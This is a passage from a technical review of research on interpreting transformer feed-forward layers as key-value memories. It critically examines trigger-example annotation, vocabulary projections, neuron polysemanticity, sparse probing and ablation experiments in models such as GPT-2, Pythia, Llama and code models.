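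People find concepts even in the word lists of random vectors. In the Wikipedia model, all of these concepts were names, which make up much of its vocabulary. In GPT-2, the students marked 4% of the random vectors' tokens as semantic, against 24.9% of the values' tokens. So the values do contain meaningful sets of words, although in each model the headline figure for random vectors is about two fifths of the figure for the values.

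These sets occur in every layer, including those with almost no agreement in the 2020 test. Many values in lower layers can therefore be read with the output embedding, so a change of embedding space can't be the whole reason they failed that test. In the 2022 study, Geva and colleagues also used these readings to choose ten values in GPT-2 by what they promote. Raising the weights of those values made the model's output almost 50% less toxic.

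But the students saw only the values and did not compare their concepts with the patterns in their paired keys. A value such as "drinks, coffee, tea" may therefore belong to a key that responds to restaurants or to something unrelated. The study is better evidence that values have meanings than that keys and values match.

Another possibility is that values in lower layers supply information to the keys of later layers instead of predicting the next word. The agreement test can't detect this, but several later studies offer evidence for it.

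### Values that push down the key's own token

The agreement test uses only the top of a value's ranking. Tokens at the bottom have negative scores, so the value lowers their probability. Voita and colleagues examined both ends of the ranking for token detectors (keys that are active almost only on a few particular tokens) in the 66-billion-weight OPT model.

| Token detected | Layer | Among the tokens the value raises most | Among the tokens it lowers most |
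|---|---|---|---|
| title | 1 | holder, holders, sponsor | title, titles |
| weather | 5 | patterns, conditions | weather |
| school | 10 | girl, boy, district | school, schools |

"Title holder", "weather patterns" and "school district" are all natural phrases, so these values favour likely next words, even in the first layers. Geva and colleagues expected values to do this but mostly didn't find it at that depth. The examples come from a much larger model and from its most selective keys, so they don't contradict the low agreement rate, but they show that low layers can contain matching key-value pairs.

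For over 80% of the token detectors, the value points away from the tokens that activate the key. The residual stream at "weather" starts as the vector for "weather" and has to end as a prediction of what comes next. Researchers had assumed that later additions gradually obscure the current word, but Voita and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that some keys and values actively subtract it.

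The 80% needs a baseline too. If values had no general tendency to lower common tokens, an unrelated value would point away from a given token about half the time, and shuffling the pairs would give the exact figure. The count also treats slightly and strongly negative scores the same. The negative scores could simply reflect next-word prediction, since a word rarely follows itself. A value that lowers the probability of "weather" after "weather" improves that prediction, whether or not it also clears space in the residual stream.

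The 2022 study concluded that feed-forward layers work mainly by raising tokens' scores, not lowering them. This only appears to conflict with the result from Voita and colleagues, because the two studies looked at different tokens. The 2022 study followed the leading candidates for the next word, while Voita and colleagues followed the current word, which is seldom a candidate.

### Comparing the two rows directly

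Keys and values both have d entries, so one can compare them directly, without projecting them onto the vocabulary. The usual measure is the cosine, the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors with opposite directions.

In the toy layer, the inner product of k₁ = (1, 0, −1) with v₁ = (0, 1, 2) is −2, and the cosine is about −0.63. The first key has a coefficient of 3 on the earlier prefix vector (2, −1, −1), so the layer adds 3 · v₁ and changes the vector to (2, 2, 5). The vector's inner product with k₁ falls from 3 to −3, so a copy of the same key in the next layer would be inactive (if we ignore attention and normalisation). The pair has removed the direction that activated it. A pair with a positive cosine would have reinforced that direction.

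*Closed Gates Leak* (2026) reports median cosines between rows and their paired output rows in three ungated models, with values of −0.362 for Pythia-160m, −0.096 for GPT-2 and −0.102 for GPT-2 medium. Two random vectors with 768 entries, the width of the small GPT-2, have a cosine between −0.07 and 0.07 about 95% of the time. The two GPT-2 values are small for a single pair, but the median of thousands of unrelated pairs would be almost exactly zero.

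### Shuffling keys and values

The agreement rate lacks a shuffled control, but one exists for the geometry of the rows. In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) trained ungated transformers in three sizes, from 29 to 405 million weights, with three random starts each. For every pair, they took the inner product of the value with the direction in which the key's coefficient rises on real text, which is the key corrected for the activation function and the normalisation. The uncorrected key gives the same sign for 96% to 99% of the pairs in the two larger sizes.

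In the largest model, 83.2% of the values point away from their keys, compared with half before training. Among the 16 pairs in each layer with the largest inner products in absolute value, 98.5% of the values point away from their keys. This extends Voita and colleagues' result from a small group of token detectors to most of the pairs in a layer, although Oh and colleagues measure the key's direction instead of particular tokens.

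Oh and colleagues tested whether the pairing matters as a whole by scoring the symmetry of a matrix that describes how the layer responds to small changes in its input. The matrix is more symmetric the more closely the values lie along their keys, in either the same or the opposite direction. For a single pair, the score is the squared cosine, which would be 0.4 for the first toy pair. They then randomly shuffled the values among the keys in each layer up to 999 times and recomputed the score each time. Every trained model scored higher than all of its shuffled versions, while untrained models scored within the shuffled range, so training does relate particular keys to particular values.

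In the middle layers, only about a third of the symmetry comes from keys and their own values. The rest comes from pairs of keys in which each key's value lies along the other key. The agreement test would miss these relations because it compares each key only with its own value.

In another experiment, Oh and colleagues shuffled the values partway through training, then continued training. Each value turned towards the one its new key would have had without the shuffle, while the keys barely moved. The value adapts to the key because it receives training signals only from texts on which its key is active. When the shuffle came early enough, the values reached a cosine of only about 0.5 with their expected directions, but the model predicted text as well as one trained without the shuffle. Many different pairings evidently work equally well, so a given pair seems to be one of many ways to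 divide up the work rather than a stored fact that the model needs.

The opposition also depends on the order of tokens in the training text. When Oh and colleagues trained small models on web text with the tokens in random order, the strongest pairs no longer showed a clear tendency toward opposition. They do not settle why training on ordinary text produces it.

### How many values act on the next word

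Oh and colleagues then checked what each value in the largest models does when its key is active. They measured each value's effect on the keys of later layers and on the scores of possible next tokens, and counted an effect on the output as large if it exceeded a quarter of the gap between the two highest scores.

Only about one pair in twelve had a large effect on the output, and five in six of those were in the last quarter of the layers. Seven in ten pairs counteracted their own key, influenced the keys of the next layers, and changed the output scores by less than the cutoff. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, and a value below it still has some effect on the next word. But if these proportions roughly hold for other models, a ranking of the vocabulary describes the main effect of only a minority of values.

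This gives a second explanation for the near-zero agreement in layers 1 to 10, one that doesn't depend on the embedding space. Most of the values there may act by changing which later keys become active. It also makes the 3.5% look better. Five sixths of one twelfth of all pairs, concentrated in a quarter of the layers, is about 28% of the pairs in those layers. If the 2020 model had a similar share, and the agreeing pairs were among those with a large effect, about one in eight of the values that act on the next word would predict it exactly on the key's single best example. That would be a respectable result for such a strict test, but the estimate combines two very different models, one trained on Wikipedia and the other on educational web pages.

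### Gated layers and the sign of the coefficient

In a gated layer, each neuron has three rows to compare, one each from G, U and V. Gerstner and Schütze sorted the neurons of 12 gated models, including Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models, by the cosines between these rows. They count a cosine as clearly different from zero if it is above 0.5 or below −0.5. The sign of the cosine between the G and V rows doesn't matter, because reversing both the U and V rows leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, so there are six classes.

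| Value compared with U row | Value also lies along the G row | Value unrelated to the G row |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | enrichment | conditional enrichment |
| Opposite direction | depletion | conditional depletion |
| Unrelated | proportional change | orthogonal output |

In a conditional enrichment neuron, the U row and the value might both correspond to "review" as the next word, while the G row corresponds to the next word being a verb. When the vector indicates a verb, the neuron strengthens "review" if the vector already favours it and weakens it further if the vector disfavours it. A conditional depletion neuron would do the reverse.

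In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of the neurons have a value that lies along one of the other two rows, and the share reaches half in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons. In all 12 models, the median cosine between the U row and the value is positive in the early and middle layers and negative in the last ones. The cosines are almost never close to 1, so a value typically adds something related to what its neuron responds to, not an exact copy. For example, Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron that responds to "Ireland" and adds "Dublin".

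*Closed Gates Leak* suggests how the positive cosines can have the same effect as the opposition in ungated models, though the two seem contradictory. ReLU cuts negative inputs to zero, but Swish gives about −0.27 for an input of −1. If the inner product is −1 with the G row and 2 with the U row, the coefficient is about −0.54, and the layer subtracts a little of the value. In this case, an enrichment neuron reduces the direction it would strengthen if the gate were open.

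*Closed Gates Leak* measured damping, which is how far a layer's output cancels what the previous feed-forward layer added. In every gated model it examined, neurons with a value along the U row and a nearly closed gate supplied 71% to 140% of the damping. The figure can exceed 100% because the same kind of neuron adds to the stream when its gate is open. Ungated models have no such leak and instead damp through active keys with opposed values. The cosine alone can therefore be misleading about what a gated neuron does on most text.

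The sign problem also affects the agreement test. A gated neuron has no single list of top prefixes, because each of its two inner products can be positive or negative. In *GLUScope*, which describes a tool for such neurons, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) point out that the four combinations of signs sometimes have quite different functions. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) examined a neuron in OLMo-7B that raises the probability of "when" if its coefficient is strongly negative. A fair agreement test would take the prefixes that give this neuron its most negative coefficients and compare the next token with the bottom of the value's ranking, whereas the original test would record a failure.

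Gerstner and Schütze's late-layer examples also suggest a different reading of the agreement found in 2020. One enrichment neuron in layer 28 of OLMo-7B is active when the residual stream already favours "review" as the next word, for instance at the line break after an e-book's description, and its value then promotes "review" further. Its top prefix and its value would agree in the 2020 test. But earlier layers, not this neuron, have learned that reviews follow book descriptions, and the neuron strengthens their prediction.

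Agreement in the upper layers could come largely from pairs like this, since the residual stream in the 2020 model also contains a good guess at the next word from about layer 10 onwards. Comparing the cosines of the pairs that agree with those of the pairs that don't would test this. If the agreeing pairs had mostly high cosines, they would amplify predictions, and if their cosines were near zero, they would be closer to the original picture of a pattern stored with its continuation. Gerstner and Schütze concede that they chose their examples because they expected them to be interpretable, so we can't infer from them how common such neurons are.

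A cosine threshold alone doesn't show that a neuron's own rows are specially related, because all rows in a layer might share a common direction. According to Oh and colleagues, *Weakening Neurons* (Gerstner, Hilal AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2026) addressed this for gated models. It used the same cosine to sort neurons into strengthening and weakening ones and compared them with mismatched rows.

### One value for several patterns

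The average key in the annotated sample responded to 3.6 patterns, which makes it hard for its value to predict the next word for all of them. The layer adds the same vector, apart from its size, whichever pattern is present. If one key responded to both "owing in large" and clock times, the words that follow each would share one ranking, and only one word could come first.

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) presents ROTATE, a method for separating such mixtures using only the model's weights. ROTATE ranks the vocabulary with a row and uses kurtosis to measure how strongly a few tokens stand out from the rest. It then turns the row to make a few tokens stand out more, with a penalty for turning it too far. The result is a *vocabulary channel*, a direction close to the original row that stands for a narrow set of words. The method then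 hides those words and repeats the search, 50 times per row.

The test used 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it, with the G row as the input side. A language model described each channel, then wrote texts that fit the description and texts that didn't. A channel counted as faithful if the neuron was significantly more active on the fitting texts.

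| | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, ROTATE channels | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Faithful, better of two sparse autoencoder methods | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Faithful, random baseline | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

About half of the channels in Gemma fail even this fairly mild test, so the split is far from complete. But when Avrahamy and colleagues removed one channel from the G row, the neuron's activity fell towards zero on the texts that matched the channel and stayed about the same on its other texts. For many neurons, then, the input row seems to be a sum of separable parts that respond to different texts.

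On the output side, they removed a channel from the value and inserted the resulting vector into a prompt that asks the model to copy whatever is at that position, so that the model would express the vector in words. The channel's own words became 87% to 90% less frequent in the answers. When they removed a different channel, those words became 14% to 24% more frequent on average, with a very wide spread. Some of the drop follows from the method, because the removed direction is by construction the one on which those words score highest. The prompt is also unusual, so the result is better evidence of what the value contains than of what it does in ordinary text.

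Avrahamy and colleagues tested the input and output sides separately and point out that different texts activate different input channels, while an active neuron adds all its output channels at once. A finer agreement test could therefore be run by collecting the texts that match each input channel, noting which tokens follow them, and looking for those tokens among all the channels of the value, with shuffled values as the control. A key with a "part" channel and a clock-time channel could then pass for both patterns, whereas the original test would give it one chance with one word.

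## Whether a shared pattern makes a row a detector

If all 25 trigger examples of a key end with "press", the shared-pattern claim holds for that key. Calling the key a detector, as Geva and colleagues do, also requires the selectivity claim and, for many readers, the use claim.

### Recall, precision and effect

A key that detects a pattern should meet three conditions:

- it is active on most prefixes that contain the pattern (high *recall*);
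- most prefixes on which it is active contain the pattern (high *precision*);
- changing its coefficient changes the model's output in a way that fits the pattern.

Suppose that 10,000 of the 100 million prefixes in a corpus end with "press", and that a hypothetical key is active on 6,000 of them and on 54,000 other prefixes. Its recall is 60%, but its precision is only 10%, because it is active on 60,000 prefixes in all. Even so, the 25 prefixes that activate it most strongly could all end with "press". The next table shows how recall and precision might change if we ignore weak activations.

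| Coefficients counted | Active prefixes | Ending with "press" | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All above 0 | 60,000 | 6,000 | 60% | 10% |
| Above 1 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 45% | 50% |
| Above 3 | 1,000 | 950 | 9.5% | 95% |
| The 25 largest | 25 | 25 | 0.25% | 100% |

Counting only strong activations as detections gives high precision, but the key then misses nine in ten occurrences of the pattern. The layer also has no such cutoff, because it adds the value whenever the coefficient is positive. If the coefficients average 2 on the "press" prefixes and 0.5 on the others, about 69% of what this key adds over the whole corpus goes to prefixes without the pattern.

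The invented key is still about 1,100 times more likely to be active on a prefix that ends with "press" than on any other, so it does correlate with the pattern. Its precision is low because the pattern is rare. Real keys are usually much less selective, since a typical prefix activates 10% to 50% of the keys in a layer. A key that is active on 10% of all prefixes, including every one that ends with "press", would have a precision of 0.1% for that pattern.

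### What the top 25 leave out

The annotators would have read 0.04% of the prefixes that activate the invented key. Reading 25 of the 60,000 prefixes chosen at random would take the same time, and on average only two or three would end with "press". If all 25 random prefixes did, we could say with 95% confidence that the key's precision was at least 89%. The top 25 can't support that kind of estimate because they leave out the prefixes with smaller coefficients.

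A larger corpus can make a list of top examples more misleading, since it contains more rare and extreme cases. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues show this in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* with one neuron from the smallest Pythia model. On 300 million tokens, the neuron was active on many unrelated word sequences, including "prime factors". On ten billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples were activations on the letters "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe". Under the 2020 rules, these 16 examples would count as a clear shallow pattern with 80% coverage.

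Research on image networks gives a rough idea of how common the problem is. According to *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023), earlier work that considered only the highest activations found 31% of neurons polysemantic. The 2023 study inspected 128 neurons over the whole range of activation and found about 85% polysemantic. Some increase was inevitable, because a neuron now counted as polysemantic if the concepts at any two levels were unrelated. The other 15% or so had related concepts at every level, so highly specialised neurons do exist in these networks.

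*Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) reports that, in language models, different kinds of token activate a neuron at overlapping levels, but the mixture becomes purer as activation rises. If this is typical, annotators who read only a key's highest-activating inputs will overestimate its precision.

### The same neuron in different corpora

Geva and colleagues took all their trigger examples from Wikipedia. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested how much a neuron's top examples depend on the source of the text. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, other Wikipedia text, and novels. For each neuron, they looked at the ten sentences from each collection that activated it most.

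Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each collection. Its top sentences from Quora were questions about what a song means. Those from the question-answering passages began with a date and described historical events, and those from the novels described characters taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. On average, the annotators found 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections.

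Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how the vectors are arranged. Sentences with similar meanings have neighbouring vectors, and the four collections occupy largely separate regions, which a simple classifier can tell apart. The sentences furthest in a given direction are therefore often neighbours within one collection, so they share a topic. In another collection, the furthest sentences in the same direction come from a different neighbourhood and share a different topic.

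If so, random directions should have patterns too. Two annotators read each list of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a top list or a random selection, and they counted a pattern only if it occurred in at least three of the sentences.

| Lists | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for 25 neurons | 20 | 2 | 3 |
| Top sentences for 33 random directions | 27 | 6 | 0 |
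| 29 random selections of sentences | 4 | 11 | 14 |

Random directions did as well as neurons, and the patterns covered about the same number of sentences in both cases, averaging 6.8 and 6.9 out of ten. The 2020 study lacked this human control, which shows that readers can find strong patterns in the top sentences even for a random direction.

The third row shows how often people find patterns in unrelated sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues report that both annotators found a pattern in 14% of random lists. But the 2020 study had one reader per key, and a single reader in Bolukbasi and colleagues' study found a pattern in about a third of the random lists on average. The rate could well have been higher under the 2020 rules, because a threshold of three is easier to reach with 25 prefixes than with ten sentences. However, the patterns in random lists were smaller, with about five sentences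 each.

The neurons in this experiment are the 768 entries of BERT's final vector for a marker token at the start of each text, not keys, so the percentages may not carry over to them. The explanation still applies to keys, because the search for a key's trigger examples also ranks vectors by their inner product with a fixed direction.

The experiment also found some directions with a stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. In any one collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs, still far more than expected by chance. The most frequently involved words were common ones such as "can" and "is". Labels that hold across several kinds of text therefore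 seem to be much rarer than labels that hold in one.

### Different meanings at different strengths

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* that a key with several meanings often has a separate range of activation for each, which would make the key easier to use. They collected the activations of neurons in BERT, GPT-2, Llama-3.2-3B and a smaller relative of BERT on texts with known classes, such as world, sports, business and technology news. For each class, a neuron's activations had a roughly bell-shaped distribution. For the neurons most strongly associated with a class, the centre of the distribution differed between classes.

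One Llama neuron was associated mostly with technology news. Texts near the centre of its activation range for that class were about microprocessors. Those near the upper end mixed technology with business, such as Wi-Fi subscription plans, and those near the lower end mixed it with sports and world news. Someone who read only the top texts might well have concluded that the neuron responds to business.

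To test the idea, Haider and colleagues tried to make each model fail on one class without losing accuracy on the others. They chose half of the neurons in one late layer of GPT-2 and 30% in Llama. They set each chosen neuron to zero either on every text or only when its activation was within 2.5 standard deviations of its average for the target class. The table shows the resulting loss of accuracy in percentage points.

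| Model and texts | Target class, always zero | Target class, zero in range | Other classes, always zero | Other classes, zero in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopaedia topics | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, news | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, encyclopaedia topics | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

The narrower intervention does less harm to the other classes in every row. But it also changes fewer activations, so it would probably do less harm even if the ranges had nothing to do with meaning. The losses for Llama are still very large, which suggests that the ranges overlap substantially. If two classes had normal distributions of equal width, centred two standard deviations apart, 69% of the activations for one class would fall within the range of the other.

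These neurons are entries of the hidden vectors between layers, not keys. Memory coefficients after ReLU are never negative, so they can't have a bell-shaped distribution around zero. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about how often keys have separate ranges, but it is another reason not to infer a key's meaning from its largest coefficients alone.

### Which patterns one key can track

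Sparse probing starts with a known pattern instead of a key. For *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues labelled text for over 100 features, such as the language of a document or the tense of a verb, and trained classifiers to predict each feature from the activations of at most k keys. With k = 1, the classifier's performance shows how well the best single key tracks the feature.

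They scored the classifiers with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are high. The invented key from earlier would have an F1 of 0.17. The models were seven sizes of Pythia, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights.

| Feature | What the probes found |
|---|---|
| French text, Go code, US patent documents | Single keys that are active almost only in the right kind of document |
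| Compound words such as "social security" | Early-layer keys that each also respond to many unrelated word sequences, and that work well in combination |
| Athletes in a particular sport | Keys that respond to most words about the sport, except that the hockey key seems to follow Canada |
| Passive verbs | A key that is active on all of them, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some participles |
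| Verbs in general | A key that is active on most verbs, but not on passive ones |

One key is active on the word "return" only in Go code, although many other programming languages use the word too. This comparison between languages shows that the key responds to context, though a list of its top examples might suggest that it responds to particular Go keywords.

A single key could often distinguish a compound word such as "social security" almost perfectly from pairs that share only one of its words. But on a wider corpus, Gurnee and colleagues found many other word sequences that activated the same keys. Adding up the activations of three such keys separated "social security" from nearly everything else. This works if the other sequences that activate each key differ. If each key is active on 1% of unrelated sequences, independently of the other two, all three are active together on only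 one in a million.

This is superposition in a real model, and word pairs suit it well because only one can occur at each position in a text.

A key with a high F1 can still have poor precision in ordinary text. One key separated the titles of scientific papers from random other tokens with an F1 above 0.95, but in a larger count, titles accounted for less than half of its activations. This can easily happen when the feature is much more common in the test set than in ordinary text. For example, if a key is active on 95% of title tokens and 0.1% of all others, its F1 is 0.97 on a test set with equal numbers of both. In running text where only one token in a thousand belongs to a title, its precision is 49%.

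Most of the key's remaining activations were on section titles. The key is therefore a poor detector of paper titles but possibly a good detector of titles in general. A key's precision and recall both depend on the description it is tested against. For a loose label such as "a 'part of' relation", one would have to decide what counts as an instance before measuring either.

Gurnee and colleagues are cautious even about their best examples. The French key also activates on French names in English text, and many programming-language keys are inactive in code comments. They consider it extremely difficult to prove that a key has a single meaning, because a rare second meaning may not show up in any sample of reasonable size.

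### How accurate written explanations are

For the 300 well-explained keys of GPT-2 XL that Huang and colleagues tested, the 64% reported earlier is the average recall and the 50% is the average precision. (Their names for the two are the other way round, because they treat the explanation as a prediction of the key's activity.)

A small classifier that combined the coefficients of 16 keys with similar explanations reached an F1 of 0.73, up from 0.60 for one key. But 16 randomly chosen keys reached 0.69, against 0.29 for one random key. With enough keys, the explanations therefore hardly matter for detecting whether a concept is present in the text. Among the 300 keys, the correlation between the automatic score and F1 was −0.1, so a better score did not mean a better F1.

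Some errors come from vague wording. More than 30% of GPT-4's explanations for this model contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". It is unclear whether this covers pasta or mozzarella. Huang and colleagues suggest that a more formal language, such as a programming language, might be better because one could check exactly what each explanation covers.

### Changing a key and watching the output

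Huang and colleagues used *interchange interventions* to test whether keys affect the output. For example, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. They run the same prompt again but replace a key's coefficient with its value on "The year after 2000 is". If the key carries the year, the answer should change to 2001.

They ran such tests on the keys whose explanations mention numbers, verbs, times or places, about 80,000 keys (27% of the total). The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, choosing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital. For each task, they ranked the keys in one of three ways and replaced the coefficients of a growing share of them.

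- Ranking by GPT-4's explanation scores did about as well as a random ranking on most tasks. It beat the random ranking only for numbers.
- Ranking by how closely each key's activity followed the relevant words did far better. In the first layer, the top 20% of keys on this ranking accounted for 80% of the effect.
- Replacing all the keys had an effect on every task, but in the middle and later layers only when the replacement covered several consecutive layers.

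In GPT-2 XL, 20% of a layer is 1,280 keys. Huang and colleagues found no task in which replacing a single key changed the model's answer in the expected way. The ranking by activity did well, which matters for the 2020 study because it suggests that keys can affect the output through a pattern they follow closely. The weak step is writing a description from a few top examples.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reports that setting the best French key to zero in the smallest Pythia model raised prediction error on French text by 8% and barely affected other languages. In the largest Pythia model, the increase on French text was only 0.2%. That model has about 44 times as many keys, so it has many more ways to make up for a missing one.

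The two results are compatible. Huang and colleagues required a particular new answer, while the French test measured small changes in probability over whole passages. A single key can make many predictions slightly worse without changing the top answer.

Measurements from the 2020 model also suggest that a single key seldom determines a layer's output, since hundreds of active keys contribute to it. Geva and colleagues compared the top-ranked token of each layer's output with the top-ranked tokens of its individual values. In every layer, the output's top token differed from that of every individual value on at least about 68% of 4,000 held-out prefixes.

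### Switching off keys in code models

The most direct test of keys chosen by their trigger examples is in the 2024 study of code models. Haider and colleagues picked programming interfaces, such as the NumPy library, which Python code usually calls with "np.". For each interface, they set to zero every row of the first matrix whose key had that interface among its top 50 prefixes, then measured how often the model still predicted the right next token.

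The experiment used 10,000 lines of code that contain the interface and 10,000 lines that don't. For Python and Go, the model had to predict the token after the interface's name, such as "array" after "np.". For Java, it had to predict the method name itself. The table gives the accuracy before and after, in percent.

| Model, language | Interface | On the interface | Drop | On other code | Drop |
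|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codegen-Mono, Python | np. | 61.06 → 41.07 | 19.99 | 61.53 → 58.10 | 3.43 |
| Codegen-Mono, Python | torch. | 59.32 → 48.36 | 10.96 | 61.74 → 60.70 | 1.04 |
| Polycoder, Python | np. | 55.19 → 41.26 | 13.93 | 80.18 → 76.18 | 4.00 |
| Polycoder, Python | torch. | 54.61 → 34.77 | 19.84 | 79.92 → 77.38 | 2.54 |
| Polycoder, Go | log. | 69.23 → 62.13 | 7.10 | 71.52 → 70.60 | 0.92 |
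| Polycoder, Go | time. | 67.23 → 35.42 | 31.81 | 71.52 → 64.56 | 6.96 |
| Polycoder, Java | .equals( | 75.59 → 63.09 | 12.50 | 79.91 → 77.87 | 2.04 |
| Polycoder, Java | .get( | 47.67 → 23.52 | 24.15 | 79.77 → 68.87 | 10.90 |

(For "torch." in Polycoder, the published drop on other code is 4.0, but the two accuracies differ by 2.54.)

In every row, accuracy on the chosen interface fell between 2 and 11 times as much as accuracy on other code. The differences are far too large to be sampling error with 10,000 lines. Haider and colleagues conclude that the model's knowledge is localised and that the selected keys are related to the interface.

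The selection rule makes this hard to accept as evidence about detectors. One matching prefix among 50 is enough to select a key, so a key with 49 unrelated prefixes counts as a NumPy key. If Haider and colleagues applied the "np." filter as they did when choosing keys to read, the experiment switched off about a third of the model's keys. Yet they partly attribute the remaining accuracy to having switched off only a small percentage of the keys. They also say they left out polysemantic keys, but they don't describe how they identified them or report how many keys they switched off for any interface.

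They report no control in which they switched off the same number of random keys. The lines without the interface are only a partial substitute, because general damage may disrupt one task more easily than the other. After "np." the model has to choose among hundreds of functions, while ordinary code contains many brackets and repeated names that are easy to predict. Before any keys were switched off, Polycoder was more accurate on other code than on the interface in all six comparisons. The two Codegen-Mono comparisons are better because their starting accuracies were nearly equal.

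The eight rows are also in almost the same order whether we sort them by the drop on the interface or by the drop on other code. This would happen if the rows differed mainly in how many keys the filter had selected. To check whether the keys are specific to one library, we could switch off the "np." keys and test "torch.", then do the reverse. This would take little work because the lines for both tests already exist.

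Two smaller problems also affect the results. The test lines came from the same collection of files as the trigger examples, so some of the selected keys may respond to those files specifically. In a layer with bias terms, setting a row to zero leaves a constant coefficient that depends on the bias, so the key's value may still contribute the same amount to every prediction.

The experiment probably shows that some of the selected keys matter for the interface, since random damage alone would be unlikely to produce a tenfold difference. It does not show how many of them matter or what any single key detects.

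### One key or a group of keys

The strongest reading of the 2020 results is the *knowledge neuron* thesis, which holds that keys and values store facts as well as simple patterns. According to *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), a critical study of the thesis, it grew out of Geva and colleagues' work, and Damai Dai and colleagues coined the term in 2022. They treat a fact as a triple of source, relation and target, such as (Canada, capital, Ottawa).

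A key that stored this fact would need high recall over different wordings of the question and high precision against questions about other countries. Switching it off should also harm this fact and few others. Trigger examples can't establish any of this. The 2024 critique makes a similar objection to GPT-4's explanations, calling their evaluation entirely observational. The OpenAI group that produced those explanations also acknowledged that it was explaining "correlations, not mechanisms".

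Huang and colleagues conclude more broadly from their interventions that single neurons are not the best unit for understanding how a model produces its output. OpenAI takes a similar view of ordinary models in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, which describes most neurons as seeming to perform many distinct functions.

Arora and colleagues, at Transluce and Stanford University, gave the best recent defence of neurons in a 2026 machine-learning conference paper. They found that circuits built from feed-forward neurons are as small as those built from sparse autoencoder features. A circuit is a set of internal units that accounts for how the model performs a task. To find a circuit, they use derivatives to estimate how much the output would change if each neuron's coefficient changed, and keep the neurons with the largest estimated effects.

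Choosing neurons by their estimated effect on the output, instead of by one matching prefix, avoids the selection problem in the code-model experiment. The small circuits, including the one for singular and plural verbs, undermine the argument that researchers must replace neurons with learned features to trace a model's computation.

The neurons in the circuit need not each detect something a person could name. In the invented example with four keys and six features, switching off the right pair of keys would remove the model's information about ships, although both keys also respond to other things. A small circuit shows that the model uses few neurons for a task, but to be a detector, a neuron also needs high precision on ordinary text, where it may take part in many other tasks.

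It may be possible to train models whose neurons are easier to read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes language models in which training forces most weights to be zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. The circuits for simple test tasks often contain neurons that correspond to natural concepts, joined by a few understandable connections. These models are less capable than ordinary models of the same size. Such neurons may be less common in ordinary models, since getting them reliably requires constraining training, but the comparison covers only a few hand-made tasks and does not measure the precision of keys in either kind of model.
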